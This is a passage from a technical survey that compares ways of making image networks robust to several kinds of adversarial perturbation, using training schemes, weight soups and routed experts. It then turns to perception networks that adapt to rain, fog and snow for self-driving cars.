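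Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small rotations or sideways shifts. In their task, the attacker moves the reliable feature to one of $N$ positions among the unreliable ones, where the classifier has trouble finding it. The average error is then at least $\tfrac12 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$. They warn that this task is much simpler than real data. A photograph contains many overlapping features, and some may remain useful under both attacks, so the size of the conflict on photographs must be measured experimentally.

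### Training on the average or on the worst attack

The obvious way to train against several attacks is to run all of them on every training picture. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. In one, the developer averages the losses on all the attacked copies of a picture. In the other, the developer keeps only the copy with the highest loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\big(f(x+\delta_i), y\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_i L\big(f(x+\delta_i), y\big).$$

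Averaging is meant to improve average accuracy, while worst-attack training is meant to improve union accuracy. Both multiply the computation needed for adversarial training by roughly the number of attack types. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ limit of 2000/255 (about 7.8).

| Trained on | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
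|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average loss | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst attack | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

With worst-attack training, the single network is 5.3 points behind the $\ell_\infty$ specialist and 3.7 behind the $\ell_1$ specialist. Its union accuracy is 5.1 points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a conflict. Clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower than with standard training but lies between the specialists' figures, so defending against a second attack type lowered it almost no further than defending against one. The test used 1,000 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, and the 1.7-point lead of worst-attack training over averaging may be due to chance.

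The network with accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5% under the two attacks has a union accuracy of 61.1%. If its failures under the two attacks were independent, its union accuracy would be about 41%, so the failures fall largely on the same pictures. Whether a picture is easy to classify apparently depends little on which of these attacks is used.

Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause of the gap, and more training data might narrow it. But Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised pictures because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. Perfect training accuracy is compatible with that explanation too, since a network can memorise the training pictures without learning such features.

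### Robustness that was not there

The same methods did worse on MNIST's handwritten digits, which are usually much easier. Tramèr and Boneh used limits of 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_1$. The specialists scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% on their own attacks, with clean accuracies from 98.5% to 99.1%. Worst-attack training gave 97.2% clean accuracy but only 52.4% union accuracy, when 71.8% would have been possible without a conflict.

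Part of the trouble was gradient masking, in which a network withstands attacks that follow its gradient but not attacks that don't. Tramèr and Boneh found the mechanism in the first layer of the $\ell_\infty$ specialist, where some filters compute roughly

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big).$$

Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise them to at most 0.3, so these filters still output zero there. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels far above 0.3, which would activate the filters. But the filters' gradient is zero at a black pixel, so a gradient-based attack can't use them to find which pixels to raise.

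Decision-based attacks avoid the problem by trying out changes to the input and using only the network's answers. Against the $\ell_\infty$ specialist, which is 99.1% accurate on clean digits, a gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack lowered accuracy to 78.1% and a decision-based one lowered it to 14.0%. The jointly trained networks had learned the same kind of filter. Part of their success on the training objective came from hidden gradients, so testing them with gradient-based attacks alone would have overstated their robustness.

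Testing each attack type separately can also miss attacks that mix them. A digit network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations had 98.9% clean accuracy and 83.8% union accuracy. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between rotating the digit and $\ell_\infty$ changes, accuracy fell to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes did less harm. On the CIFAR-10 network, which had 91.2% clean accuracy, it lowered accuracy under attack from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two such size-limited attacks doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier, and networks are often close to linear near a given picture.

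### Multi steepest descent

In worst-attack training, each attack runs from start to finish within its own limit, and the comparison comes only at the end. Maini and colleagues moved the comparison inside the attack. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation for each training picture as follows:

1. Start with no change to the picture.
2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each attack type in the direction that raises the loss fastest for that type. The $\ell_\infty$ step moves every value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $\ell_1$ step moves only the few values with the largest gradients.
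3. Pull each of the three results back inside its own limit.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the result.

A perturbation can thus begin as a faint change everywhere and continue as a strong change in a few places. It always ends within at least one of the limits, so it is among the attacks that union accuracy allows. The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the same limits as above (0.03, 0.5 and 12).

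| Trained on | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ attacks | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst attack | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

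MSD raises union accuracy to 47.0%, from 40.6% with averaging, but lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Almost all of the gain comes from better resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which reduce both networks' accuracy the most. The MSD network is only 2.7 points less accurate on those attacks than a network trained on them alone, and it is 2.7 points more accurate on $\ell_2$ attacks than a network trained only on $\ell_2$.

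The $\ell_1$ specialist in this table performs poorly, so the MSD network's 45-point lead over it is weak evidence about the effect of sharing one network across attacks. Maini and colleagues report that the specialist resisted the gradient-based attack it was trained on reasonably well but failed against decision-based attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had encountered a related problem. Their $\ell_1$ training failed when every attack changed the same share of the colour values at each step, and worked once they varied that share at random.

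On MNIST, Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD and 42.1% for worst-attack training, with clean accuracies of 98.3% and 98.6%. Tramèr and Boneh had reached 52.4% with worst-attack training, using the same limits and the same type of network. The two teams tested with different sets of attacks, but the comparison suggests that MSD's lead over well-tuned worst-attack training is smaller than the 16 points Maini and colleagues report. They show more convincingly that MSD needs less tuning. About 40% of the MSD settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the settings for worst-attack training gave one above 40%.

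### When robustness transfers

Training against one attack can help a great deal against another, but often not the other way around. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks classified 53.4% of pictures correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attack, while the one trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 16.4% correctly under $\ell_1$ attack. Their clean accuracies were close, at 90.8% and 92.0%. A developer who could train against only one of these attacks would have done far better with $\ell_1$, even though $\ell_\infty$ is the more common choice.

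Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, looked for such asymmetries among 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. These were the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, one attack that used a measure of how different two pictures look to people, and 17 semantic attacks, which make a visible change such as fog, snow, blur or a whirlpool and choose its details to fool the network. Wang and colleagues took a network already robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, trained it on one attack after another for three epochs each, and recorded how its accuracy against the other attacks changed.

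Training on a size-limited attack improved accuracy against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks lowered accuracy against the size-limited ones. In total, the losses slightly exceeded the gains. Training on the "pixel" attack lowered accuracy even against that attack. Each round of training started where the last one stopped, so these changes depend on the order of training as well as on the pair of attacks.

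Wang and colleagues explain the losses by how far each round of training moves the network's weights. Let $g$ be the size of the gradient of the average loss over two attacks, $\psi$ the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in training, and $\lambda$ the sharpest curvature of the average loss. By their approximate analysis, training on one attack does not raise the average loss as long as the weights move by less than

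$$\frac{2\,g\cos\psi}{\lambda}.$$

If the update from the attack in training points in nearly the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, $\cos\psi$ is close to 1 and the weights can move a long way before the average loss rises. If the update is nearly at a right angle to that direction, which happens only when the other attack's update opposes it, even a small step can raise the average loss. Several epochs on a single attack can easily move the weights too far, which is a reason to switch attacks after every batch.

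The team's own method does this by treating the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. It favours attacks when training on them has recently lowered the loss on both those attacks and others, and it adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried. The table gives CIFAR-10 results after ten epochs with all 21 attacks, but the times are averages over three datasets.

| Training | Clean (%) | Mean over 3 size-limited attacks (%) | Mean over 18 other attacks (%) | Time (seconds) |
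|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | – |
| One random attack per batch | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 2,387 |
| One attack per batch, chosen by reward | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 2,408 |
| All attacks on every batch, average loss | 84.56 | 53.47 | 49.46 | 47,241 |

Frequent switching removes most of the apparent conflict. Accuracy rises against both groups of attacks and on clean inputs. Running all 21 attacks on every batch takes about twenty times as long and brings no clear benefit. Choosing attacks by reward is at best slightly better than choosing them at random, because it raises accuracy against one group of attacks but lowers it against the other.

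However, these figures are averages over 21 attacks, so they don't show how many pictures the network classifies correctly under every attack. A network that scores about 50% against each attack could have a union accuracy anywhere from 0% to about 50%, depending on how much its failures overlap on the same pictures. The results are more relevant to a developer who expects fog on some days and blur on others than to one who expects an attacker who can choose among all 21 attacks.

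### Mixing weights after training

All these methods fix the balance between attack types during training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, found a way to set it afterwards. They started from a network robust to one type of attack and fine-tuned a copy of it for each of the others, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Then they combined the weights $\theta_i$ of these networks into a single network, which they call a soup:

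$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The soup is an ordinary network that takes no more compute to run than any of its ingredients. Averaging a standard and an adversarially trained transformer destroyed clean accuracy in the previous section, but averaging works here because all the ingredients are fine-tuned copies of one network, so their weights still correspond. Moving $w$ from one ingredient to another gradually trades one type of robustness for the other.

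On CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 128/255 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, the best soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for worst-attack training on all three types. That soup contained only the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ networks. Mixing after training therefore loses about five points, but it lets the developer change the balance between attack types without retraining. Some soups withstood $\ell_2$ attacks better than the network fine-tuned for $\ell_2$.

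Croce and colleagues also used soups for shifts that involve no attacker. They combined four vision transformers, three robust to the different attack types and one fine-tuned on clean ImageNet pictures. For each new kind of picture, they tried 460 sets of mixing weights on about 1,000 labelled examples and kept the best. Some weights could be negative, which moves the soup away from a model. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, pictures with common corruptions, and "conflict" pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, as well as average accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants.

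| Network | ImageNet | Corrupted | Conflict | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean pictures | 82.64 | 64.45 | 30.47 | 55.84 |
| Trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 76.88 | 55.44 | 59.45 | 56.09 |
| AdvProp | 83.39 | 70.39 | 38.98 | 60.14 |
| One soup for all eight | 82.49 | 66.82 | 38.52 | 59.46 |
| A separate soup for each | 82.29 | 69.34 | 67.03 | 64.24 |

Using a separate soup for each kind of picture requires identifying the kind first. Separate soups gain 4.8 points on average over the shared one, and about three quarters of that gain comes from the conflict pictures. The best soups for those pictures gave the clean network a weight of −0.4, probably because that reduces reliance on texture. The search for the best soup used all 1,280 conflict pictures, including those used for the final score, so 67.03% is slightly optimistic. On most of the other variants, separate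 soups gain only one to three points, and AdvProp, a single network with no information about the shift, still does better on corrupted pictures.

Croce and colleagues found that about 100 labelled pictures, rather than a thousand, were enough to find a good soup reliably. The search chooses only four weights, so there is little to overfit. A hospital or a factory could label that many pictures from a new camera and use them to find a soup for it, provided that a mixture of the existing ingredients suits the new pictures.

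### Inferring the attack type

The remaining option is to keep a specialist for each attack type and use a router to choose between them. Routing is easy for some pairs of attacks. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a program could send pictures with black corners to a rotation specialist and the rest to an $\ell_\infty$ specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would match the specialists' average accuracy on the two attacks. A single network trained on both attacks had lower average accuracy, although it could in principle have learned the same rule.

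Size-limited attacks leave less obvious traces. By the break-even formula, a router choosing between Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ specialists must be right about 87% of the time to beat the single network on average. Union accuracy is harder to improve, because even with perfect routing an attacker can pick, for each picture, whichever attack type its specialist fails on. The attacker can also try to make the router choose the wrong specialist.

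Maini, Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that a change which fools the router is less able to fool the specialist that receives the picture. This protects the system only if the specialists can correctly classify pictures sent to them by mistake. Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$ specialist could not, since it was only 16.4% accurate under $\ell_1$ attack.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, chose their experts with this danger in mind. They avoided training a full specialist for each attack, and built a conditional network as follows:

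1. Train one network against $\ell_1$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. Connect them by a curve of networks with weights $(1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Train $\omega$ with MSD so that networks all along the curve withstand the three attack types.
3. Find the accuracy of each network on the curve under its most damaging attack type. Keep only networks within 2 points of the best.
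4. From those, pick the best on clean pictures and the best on each of the three attack types.
5. Identify the three layers that matter most under attack. Give each of them four versions, taken from the four chosen networks, and a small router that picks one version per input. Share all the other layers.
6. Fine-tune the routers and the four versions together on clean and attacked pictures.

Zhang and Wang compared this system with MSD and with ERMC, a method that deploys a single network from such a curve. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 on ImageNet-100.

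| System | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.72 | 15.21 | 69.90 | 35.84 |
| ERMC | 55.65 | 15.86 | 67.22 | 37.52 |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 18.23 | 73.58 | 39.65 |

Robust CurveMoE leads by 2 to 3 points in union accuracy and by about 3 to 4 in clean accuracy. The routers may not account for all of this lead. The system has more parameters than the single networks, and its fine-tuning gives clean pictures a weight of 0.4 in the loss, which could explain part of the gain in clean accuracy. Zhang and Wang do not test the same network fine-tuned with one version of each layer, a comparison that would show how much the choice between versions adds.

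Zhang and Wang attacked the routers directly, using an $\ell_\infty$ attack that tries to steer the image to the $\ell_1$ expert while also making that expert fail. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 38.18% under this attack, compared with 41.96% under the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack. When they relaxed the limit in step 3 from 2 points to 10, which admits more specialised experts, accuracy rose to 47.53% under the ordinary attack but fell to 15.67% under the steering attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed (73.58% with the strict limit, 73.84% with the loose one), so a developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have picked the loose limit, which is far more vulnerable to steering.

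The union figures may also be too high, because they do not include the steering attack. That attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.58%. If it used the same $\ell_\infty$ limit as the main tests and 14.58% is the accuracy of the whole system, the true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, well below the reported 18.23% and slightly below both baselines. Under the same assumptions, union accuracy on ImageNet-100 is at most 38.18%, no more than 0.7 points above ERMC. The steering attack does not apply to the baselines, which have no router, but other attacks might lower their figures too.

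In this system, attacking the router and the expert together did more damage than the ordinary attack, despite the conflict that Maini, Chen and colleagues describe between the two aims. Zhang and Wang tested steering in only one direction. An $\ell_1$ attacker could instead try to send pictures to the $\ell_\infty$ expert, and the asymmetry in Tramèr and Boneh's results suggests that this could do more damage.

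## Driving in rain, fog and snow

Rain, fog and snow are recognisable conditions that recur, so the developer of a self-driving car can prepare a set of parameters for each one and have the car load it whenever that condition returns. Weather also doesn't react to the network as an attacker does. Driving in bad weather therefore suits conditional networks, provided that the car can identify the weather and that the weather matches one of the prepared conditions.

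Much of the work concerns object detection, in which a network draws a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist and names its class. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. In the results below, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

### DISC: one set of statistics per weather

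The simplest conditional network for weather switches only the stored statistics of its batch normalisation layers. Mirza, Masana and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions*, call their version DISC. It works as follows:

1. Train a detector on labelled pictures taken in clear weather, then freeze all its weights.
2. Pass a small number of unlabelled foggy pictures through it and let the means and variances in the normalisation layers adjust to them.
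3. Store these statistics under "fog". Do the same for rain and snow.
4. While driving, load the set that matches the current weather.

The detector's output for picture $x$ is $f(x;\theta,s)$, with weights $\theta$ and statistics $s$. Adding a new weather condition changes neither $\theta$ nor the stored statistics for clear weather, $s_{\text{clear}}$. When the car correctly identifies clear weather, the detector therefore draws the same boxes as before on every picture, and its accuracy doesn't change. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because training on fog overwrites weights that the network needs in clear weather, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

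The guarantee depends on knowing the weather. DISC assumes the weather is known, and Mirza and colleagues suggest detecting it with a rain sensor or a separate classifier. They also tried loading statistics from the wrong weather condition. Statistics from rain or snow did about as well in the other conditions as those from clear weather, or better, so confusing rain with snow does little harm. Statistics from fog gave a clear improvement only in fog, and they lowered the score in snow.

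### DILAM: one set of scales and offsets per weather

Correct statistics restore the average level and spread of each channel, but they can't make the network rely more on channels that remain useful in fog and less on those that don't. DILAM, which Leitner, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *Sit Back and Relax*, developed as a successor to DISC, trains the layers' scales and offsets instead. It needs no labels for the bad weather. For each normalisation layer $l$ except the first few, it records the mean $\hat\mu_l$ and variance $\hat\sigma_l^2$ of the activations on clear pictures. It then passes batches of foggy pictures through the network and adjusts the scales and offsets to reduce

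$$|\mu_l - \hat\mu_l| + |\sigma_l^2 - \hat\sigma_l^2|,$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ come from the foggy batch. The method compares these values at each position in the picture separately. That suits road scenes, where the sky is nearly always at the top and the road at the bottom. One pass through the unlabelled pictures is enough, and the other weights stay frozen.

The scales and offsets make up less than 2% of a typical detector's parameters, so storing separate sets for rain, fog and snow adds less than 6%. DISC also stores two numbers per channel, a mean and a variance, so it should need a similar amount of storage.

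Both teams tested on KITTI, a collection of German road scenes with 7,481 labelled pictures, nearly all taken in good weather. They simulated rain at 200 mm per hour, fog with 30 metres of visibility, and heavy snow. Leitner and colleagues published running means, such as the average over clear weather, rain and fog after the detector had learned fog. Since neither method changes its earlier sets, subtraction recovers the score for each weather condition. For example, DILAM's score in fog is $3 \times 71.7 - 2 \times 85.2 = 44.7$. Rounding can shift the recovered scores by up to 0.35 points.

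| Detector | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear weather only | 90.1 | 64.5 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| DISC | 90.1 | 68.1 | 27.8 | 24.8 | 52.7 |
| DILAM | 90.1 | 80.3 | 44.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 |

Training the scales and offsets improves the score roughly three to six times as much as replacing the statistics does. The score on the worst shift is still only 44.7, about half the score in clear weather.

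### Choosing the set

DILAM uses a linear classifier to label each image as clear, rain, fog or snow, based on the features after the detector's first three convolutional layers. The detector then loads the scales and offsets for that weather into the layers that follow, so each image needs only one pass. Leaving the first layers unadapted lowers the detection score slightly.

| Features used | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
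|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three layers | 90.0% | 89.8% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| All layers | 99.8% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Misidentifying the weather in one clear picture in ten would again lower accuracy on clear pictures. Leitner and colleagues take a majority vote over the current frame and the previous seven, and they report that the vote identified the weather correctly for every test picture. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would get fewer than five of eight votes right only 0.5% of the time. But consecutive frames from a real camera look alike, so a wet road that causes one error may cause eight in a row. Voting also delays the switch by a few frames when the weather changes, which is probably harmless on a car that records many frames per second.

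### Fine-tuning and joint training

A network fine-tuned on each weather condition in turn can forget severely. Leitner and colleagues' fine-tuned network averaged 86.5 on clear weather and rain after one pass through the rain pictures. After one pass through the fog pictures, it averaged 30.6 over clear weather, rain and fog. Its average on clear weather and rain had therefore fallen to at most about 46, even if it scored zero in fog. It ended at 63.3 over all four conditions, below DILAM's 68.9, although it had labels for every picture and DILAM had them only for clear weather.

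Training jointly on all the weather conditions works better than DILAM. After one pass through labelled images, the network reached a mean of 73.9 when training changed only a shared set of scales and offsets, which is 5 points above DILAM. When training changed every weight, the mean was 80.0, or 11 points above DILAM.

One pass is very little training for a generalist. In the earlier experiments by Mirza and colleagues, joint training until convergence gave a mean of 97.2, compared with 84.9 after one pass and 59.7 for DISC. Since no score can exceed 100, the converged generalist must have scored at least 88.8 in each weather. The original detector scored 91.7 in clear weather, so the generalist lost at most 2.9 points there. Such a high score is surprising in fog with 30 metres of visibility, when distant cars should be almost invisible. Simulated fog fades objects by a fixed formula,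 so it may be easier for a network to undo than real fog.

These results favour a generalist when a developer has labelled images for every weather condition. DISC and DILAM are for developers who have labels only for clear weather, or who can't retrain the whole network each time they add a condition.

Neither paper gives a usable figure for the gap between a single network and one trained for a particular weather condition. Both list results for a separate network per condition, but the numbers are too low to fit that description. Leitner and colleagues' separate networks average 86.6 over clear weather and rain. Even a score of zero in fog would only lower the average to 57.7, but the table gives 30.5. The most likely explanation is that both teams ran the newest network in every condition being scored, instead of switching to the matching one.

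### Adapting the picture instead of the network

An earlier design leaves the whole network alone and changes its input. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *Don't Worry About the Weather*, worked mainly on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. They trained a small image-to-image network, called an input adapter, for each of seven conditions, including snow, dusk, sun glare and a rainy night. They had no segmentation labels for these conditions, so they made their own:

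1. Run a standard segmentation network on a drive recorded under bright cloud, and keep its output as approximate labels.
2. Train an image translator that gives the same street scenes the look of night, snow or another condition without moving anything in them.
3. Train one adapter per condition to alter the translated pictures so that the frozen segmentation network gives the labels from step 1 again.
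4. Train a classifier to recognise the condition and choose the adapter.

The adapted picture only has to produce the right output from the segmentation network, even if it doesn't look like a clear day to a person. The adapter processes about 20 pictures per second and the segmentation network about 3, so adapting adds roughly 15% to the running time.

Porav and colleagues compared this system with a generalist fine-tuned on all the conditions and with specialists chosen by the same classifier. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that both the prediction and the label assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over classes. RobotCar contains drives around Oxford, here with translated pictures, and BDD is a separate collection of real, hand-labelled pictures.

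| System | RobotCar, eight conditions | BDD |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 38.37 | 40.70 |
| Generalist | 44.95 | 41.00 |
| Specialists with classifier | 48.61 | 43.19 |
| Adapters with classifier | 58.91 | 45.03 |

The RobotCar column probably makes the adapters look better than they are, because the "correct" labels there are the frozen network's own output on the untranslated pictures. The fine-tuned networks also did worse than the unchanged one in shadows, snow and dusk, which suggests the fine-tuning went badly. On BDD, the adapters lead the generalist by 4.0 points and the specialists by 1.8. None of the systems had trained on BDD, so that column partly measures how well they handle new cities and cameras.

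The classifier was right 91% of the time. It mostly confused snow, dusk and cloudy daylight with one another, and Porav and colleagues report that these mistakes had little effect because the three conditions look similar.

### Generalists and specialists in real bad weather

The best evidence on how a network trained on all conditions compares with one trained on a single condition comes from images of real weather with human labels. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, and compared four segmentation networks trained on each condition separately and on all four together. The networks trained on all four conditions scored higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons and lower in the other two, by 0.1 and 0.9 points.

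*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on the same dataset with small networks designed for cars, and its results point in the same direction. The table gives the mIoU for one network from each study: HRNet from 2021, and SeaFormer, a compact transformer, from 2026.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, specialists | 70.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
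| HRNet, generalist | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SeaFormer, specialists | 75.4 | 52.0 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| SeaFormer, generalist | 76.0 | 54.7 | 69.1 | 70.8 |

The generalist outscores the specialist in every column, so a router could not make these specialists worth using. *ACDC* tested this by sending every picture to the specialist for its true condition. With HRNet, the specialists scored 70.9 over the whole test set and the generalist scored 75.0.

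*ACDC* takes the result as a sign that the networks are large enough to represent all four conditions at once. The amount of data probably matters too, as it did for the art specialist on PACS, because each specialist trained on images of only one condition. Specialists that started from the generalist's weights might do better.

The generalist also stayed accurate in clear weather. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, a standard set of clear-weather scenes, when trained on Cityscapes alone, and 81.2 when trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together. Adding Cityscapes to the training data changed its bad-weather score only slightly, from 75.0 to 74.8.

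Leta and colleagues' network adjusts to each image without a weather label. A small second branch first learns to reconstruct clear scenes from artificially fogged ones. The network then averages the features of both branches over the whole image, uses these averages to compute a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel of the second branch, and adds the scaled branch to the main one. This resembles DILAM's switch of scales, except that the multipliers vary continuously and the network computes them itself.

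Adding a second branch and training on fog raised one small network's score in dense fog from 56.1 to 74.1 on artificially fogged Cityscapes scenes, while its clear-weather score fell from 77.8 to 76.9. As a control, Leta and colleagues widened the original network to the same size and gave it the same fog training, but it reached only 57.8 in dense fog. Training on a known shift usually helps much more than that, so the control may have been poorly tuned, and the second branch may account for less of the improvement than these scores suggest.

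Separate parameters for each weather can also fail to help at the last stage of the system, where the car ignores any box whose detection confidence is below a threshold set by the developer. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports no gain from setting a separate threshold for each weather, with a penalty for detection errors between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Information about individual boxes was useful. On one dataset, adding the detector's outputs for each box to a model that used only the context lowered the penalty by 2.8%.

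### When the weather has no name

DILAM's classifier chose among four conditions, three of them simulated at full strength. Real weather includes drizzle, sleet, patchy fog and wet snow at dusk. A system that always loads one complete set has to treat each of these as one of its listed conditions.

Confusing some conditions does more harm than confusing others. *ACDC* tested each specialist version of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, in the other conditions. In rain, the snow specialist scored 69.3 and the rain specialist 73.5, so a wrong guess about sleet would probably lower the score by a few points. At night, the daytime specialists scored between 38.0 and 46.0, compared with 59.2 for the night specialist, but the system can use a clock and a light sensor to determine whether it is night.

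A developer can also put combinations on the list, as Porav and colleagues did with their rainy night, but the list then grows quickly. Day and night, combined with clear weather and three strengths each of rain, fog and snow, make 20 entries. DILAM's sets are each less than 2% of the detector's size, so 20 of them would still take up less than 40% of the space of a second detector. Collecting pictures for each entry would be harder, especially for rare combinations. Porav and colleagues' system can add an entry automatically when its classifier detects pictures unlike any stored condition. It copies the nearest adapter and retrains it. For very overexposed sunshine, this took about 40 minutes and raised the segmentation score from 44.2 to 55.0.

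Finer entries are also harder to tell apart. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, found an extreme case in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The program had to make a simulated figure walk using only camera pictures, and the shifts made the figure's torso several times heavier. Zhao kept the original controller and added small experts, each correcting its actions for one shift. A frozen image network turned the last few pictures into a list of numbers, which the system used to choose one expert or none.

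The detector easily told shifted conditions from normal ones. Its area under the curve (AUC) was at least 0.99, meaning it ranked a random shifted example as more unusual than a random normal one at least 99% of the time. Telling one shift from another was harder. Zhao tried eight methods of separating torso weights that had experts (3 and 5 times normal) from new weights (4, 6 and 8 times normal), and their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. For the walking figure, the spread of examples within one shift was about eight times the distance to the nearest other shift.

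The experts' results suggest that deciding whether to apply a correction matters more than choosing which expert to use. Applying one correction in all conditions lowered the score under normal conditions by 410 points, while choosing an expert at random did surprisingly well under shifted conditions. But the experts achieved little, adding 5 to 8 points to scores of about 26. Scores on the same measure exceed 900 under milder changes such as lower friction.

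These shifts differ only in degree and are hard to see, whereas fog and snow already produce different features in DILAM's first three layers. Zhao's result therefore applies better to telling moderate rain from heavy rain than to telling rain from snow. Mistaking one strength for a neighbouring one may also do less harm, since the two probably need similar parameters.

### Weights computed from a measurement

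If a shift varies by degree and a sensor can measure it, the network doesn't need a list of names at all. Subspace-configurable networks, which Saukh and colleagues proposed in 2023, take a measured quantity $\alpha$, such as the angle by which a picture is rotated, and compute the weights from it:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \beta_i(\alpha)\,\theta_i.$$

The $\theta_i$ are $D$ complete sets of weights, and a small extra network turns $\alpha$ into the coefficients $\beta_i$. All of them train together on pictures with many values of $\alpha$. This is similar to the model soups described above, except that the coefficients come from a formula rather than a search on labelled pictures. The device needs to recompute the weights only when $\alpha$ changes. This method takes more storage than DILAM because each $\theta_i$ is as large as the whole network.

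*HyperNets and their application to learning spatial transformations* (2018) describes a related network that takes the sine and cosine of an angle and computes weights for rotating a picture by that angle, though not for classifying it. The sine and cosine avoid a jump between 359 and 0 degrees, which are almost the same rotation.

For fog, $\alpha$ could be the visibility in metres. A network could then have suitable weights for 80 metres even if it was trained only on pictures taken at 50 and 100 metres. Snow is harder to reduce to one number because falling flakes, a white road and a half-covered lens affect the picture in different ways.

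A generalist can handle a range of weather strengths without measuring them if its training includes them. Leta and colleagues trained one small network on three densities of fog, and its score fell only slightly, from 76.3 in the lightest fog to 75.7 and then 74.2 in the densest. Performance is less predictable at strengths beyond the training range. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) compared detectors trained on real recordings of normal weather and light snow, and tested them in heavy snow. The new method beat an existing one by 9 points of average precision on three-dimensional boxes, although both had trained on the same weather. Listing "snow" as a known shift is therefore not enough if the training data contain only light snow.

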